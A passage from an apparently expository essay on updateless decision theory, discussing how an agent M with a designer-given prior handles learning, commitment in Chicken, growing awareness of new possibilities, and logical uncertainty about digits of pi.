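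Similar hypotheses can stop an agent from acting on what it learns about its designer's wants. Suppose she wants either rainbows or puppies, with probability 1/2 each, and M will find out which. M can make either rainbows, worth 100 if she wants them, or puppies, worth 90 if she wants them. Making whichever she wants is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth 50, so even an updateless M acts on what it learns. Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, the product she wants also has the same value if it is made in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making whichever she wants is still worth 95, so M makes rainbows even after learning that she wants puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

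Kosoy concludes that an agent can't both stay perfectly faithful to its prior and learn. To learn, it must eventually act on something like a posterior, which it can't do if it stays tied forever to worlds that didn't happen. Kosoy compares this to irreversible traps, where an agent that relies on its prior to stay safe will miss some opportunities.

Demski's "eventual learning" is a compromise in which the agent judges policies by its prior updated on all the evidence up to some past date, and that date moves forward without limit. If that date stayed a year behind the present, M would use the file's probability of 1/2 for its first year and then treat its own existence as settled. Demski offers eventual learning mainly to show what updateless agents can fail to do, and does not insist that every rational agent satisfy it.

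### Which facts to act on

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent does learn, by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant of anything. Martín Soto agrees, but argues that M's prior must still determine in advance which facts M's actions will depend on, and may do this badly.

He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If M waits to see what the other driver does and swerves when she doesn't, she gains by going straight. If M commits to going straight, she may swerve instead. But if both drivers reason this way, they crash. Even thinking about the other driver is risky, since M may realise that she won't swerve and regret not having committed sooner. M therefore has an incentive to commit early, when it knows least about whether the commitment is wise.

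M might try to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Soto answers that this decision would depend on everything M had learned, so the other driver could exploit it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on what M had learned, M would be ignoring the information. Soto concludes that no rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones for every prior, although an agent may notice that certain kinds of facts are usually safe to learn.

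If M knows how a predictor works, the right answer can be clear. In one of Demski and colleagues' cases, Omega shows you some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again. Omega asks you for $10 on heads, and pays you $100 on tails if you would have paid on heads. If Omega considers what you would do after seeing the practice tosses you actually saw, you should update on them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. In both versions, you should update on whatever the predictor holds fixed. M may not know what the predictor holds fixed, which is the kind of uncertainty Soto has in mind.

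### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can also be ignorant of something because nobody thought to include it, and conditioning cannot add it. In a chapter of Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Joe Roussos describes Naledi, who moves from South Africa to Sweden and adds snow to the types of weather she considers, which were rain, clouds and sun. Under "reverse Bayesianism", she keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. If those were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she gives snow 0.2, they become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The rule doesn't determine how probable snow should be.

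*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* argues that rationality does not generally require keeping the ratios, because doing so depends on assumptions that can fail. By contrast, de Canson thinks orthodox Bayesianism can handle new possibilities by treating them as finer divisions of old ones (*The Nature of Awareness Growth*). Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one method of adding hypotheses partway through learning loses the guarantee that the learner's opinions will merge with the truth, and they propose another method that preserves a version of that guarantee.

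Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of something new. A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan, while an open-minded one works out the prior it *should* have had at the start and follows whichever policy still available to it is best under that prior.

They also use the game of Chicken. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and nothing if the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her perfectly, so she plans to go straight whatever happens and expects the other driver to swerve. Then the other car keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. Suppose she decides she should have given such drivers a prior probability of $c$. A policy of going straight is then worth $-10c$ and a policy of swerving is worth $-1$, so she should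 swerve if $c$ is above 0.1.

An ordinary driver who foresees this could go straight just to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy its revised prior rates best. They think following the revised prior matters more. In a LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues reply that the agent gives up no expected value, as judged by the prior it now thinks it should have started with.

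Suppose M's file contains nothing about M, and M then learns that its world contains a machine that runs M's program and that the designer switched on because of a coin toss. A closed-minded M would keep using a prior that omits M. An open-minded M would add the possibility that M is running, and a natural prior for it is the 1/2 that the designer would have given before the toss. M's prior would then give even odds that M is running, even though M itself would be certain of it.

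An open-minded agent may also want to rewrite itself to be closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: being closed-minded takes less computation, staying open-minded might lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or others treat closed-minded agents differently. For example, rivals may find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective.

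The agent may also come across better principles for setting priors. Demski imagines people who have narrowed their own prior to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but a superintelligent AI could. If acting on a mixture of the two would lead to disaster, the people would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and drop the other. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

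### Facts that M can calculate

M can learn mathematical facts just by thinking, but it can't learn how a coin landed that way. Suppose the designer uses a digit far into pi instead of a coin. She writes a probability of 1/2 for "M is running" in the file, then spends a month calculating the digit and builds M only if it is odd. M later builds a successor that calculates a thousand times faster than she did. In about 43 minutes, without consulting any record, the successor can prove that the digit is odd, and therefore that one of the two outcomes in the file was never possible.

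An updateless successor is still supposed to compare policies as if both possibilities were open. This is straightforward for a coin flip, because a world where the coin landed tails is consistent. But a world where a digit of pi is different is inconsistent, and it is unclear what else would be true there.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines this problem using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which many simple programs trade on the statements, and successful programs gain influence over the prices. Suppose Omega will pay a very advanced reasoner of this kind $2 if a distant digit of pi is 1, provided the reasoner would have paid $1 if the digit were 0. After seeing enough early digits, the reasoner gives a high probability to the distant digit's true value. A policy of paying is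 therefore worth nearly $2 if the digit is 1 and nearly −$1 if it is 0. The reasoner adopts the policy only when Omega will never collect, so its ignorance no longer affects its choice.

Removing this knowledge from the reasoner's prior would be very hard. Some of the trading programs calculate pi by well-known methods, some by methods nobody has invented yet, some by random sampling and some in encrypted form. Anyone who changed the digit would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics. Omega could falsify only the calculations it recognised, but then two agents might fare differently just because they calculate pi differently, which is why the essay calls such problems unfair. The tiling theorem for updateless agents assumes fairness, so it does not show that M would keep an ignorant prior here.

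M could try to fix its prior before doing much calculation. But Demski and colleagues call such a reasoner's prior "terrible", because its probabilities can be almost anything before it has had time to think. If M fixes its prior too early, its choices will be arbitrary, and if it waits too long, it will already know the digit.

Even an updateless agent often benefits from learning first. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives the example of a clue that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the digit that Omega will use with probability 0.75. Without looking at the clue, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 dollars. If the agent looks, and pays only when the clue is 1, its policy is worth

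$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1) = 0.625$$

dollars. Looking is worthwhile as long as Omega's imagined alternative leaves the clue unchanged. An agent in this position will learn everything that it expects the predictor to hold fixed, and only then choose a policy.

Kosoy favours staying faithful to the prior about physics while updating on logic. M would then keep the 1/2 if the designer had tossed a coin, but not if she had used a digit of pi. A commenter on Soto's argument defends a similar division because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly. The commenter accepts that such an agent would lose money in muggings that depend on mathematical facts, but expects them to be rare. Soto replies that no sharp line separates calculation from observation, and that other agents might profit by not updating on logic. Still, this division seems the most workable for an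 agent that improves itself, because M has to calculate to compare policies but can leave an observation out of the comparison.

### Choosing to forget

M could also try to forget the digit, but the successor could recalculate it in 43 minutes. M would have to make the decision with a part of itself that lacked the speed or method to calculate the digit.

One commenter on updateless decision theory describes forgetting as becoming a different agent that knows less. More generally, M could follow a policy chosen by such an agent without becoming it. The less informed agent must still know enough to work out a policy, and its goals must be ones M recognises as M's own. M also has to pick this agent before seeing its policy, or M's knowledge of the digit could influence the choice.

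The designer was an agent of this kind before she began her calculation. She understood arithmetic, knew what she wanted M to do, and did not know whether the digit was odd. M could store the plan she made then and follow it long after learning the answer. But the plan would cover only the situations she had thought of, and as M improved, it would meet more and more situations the plan didn't cover.
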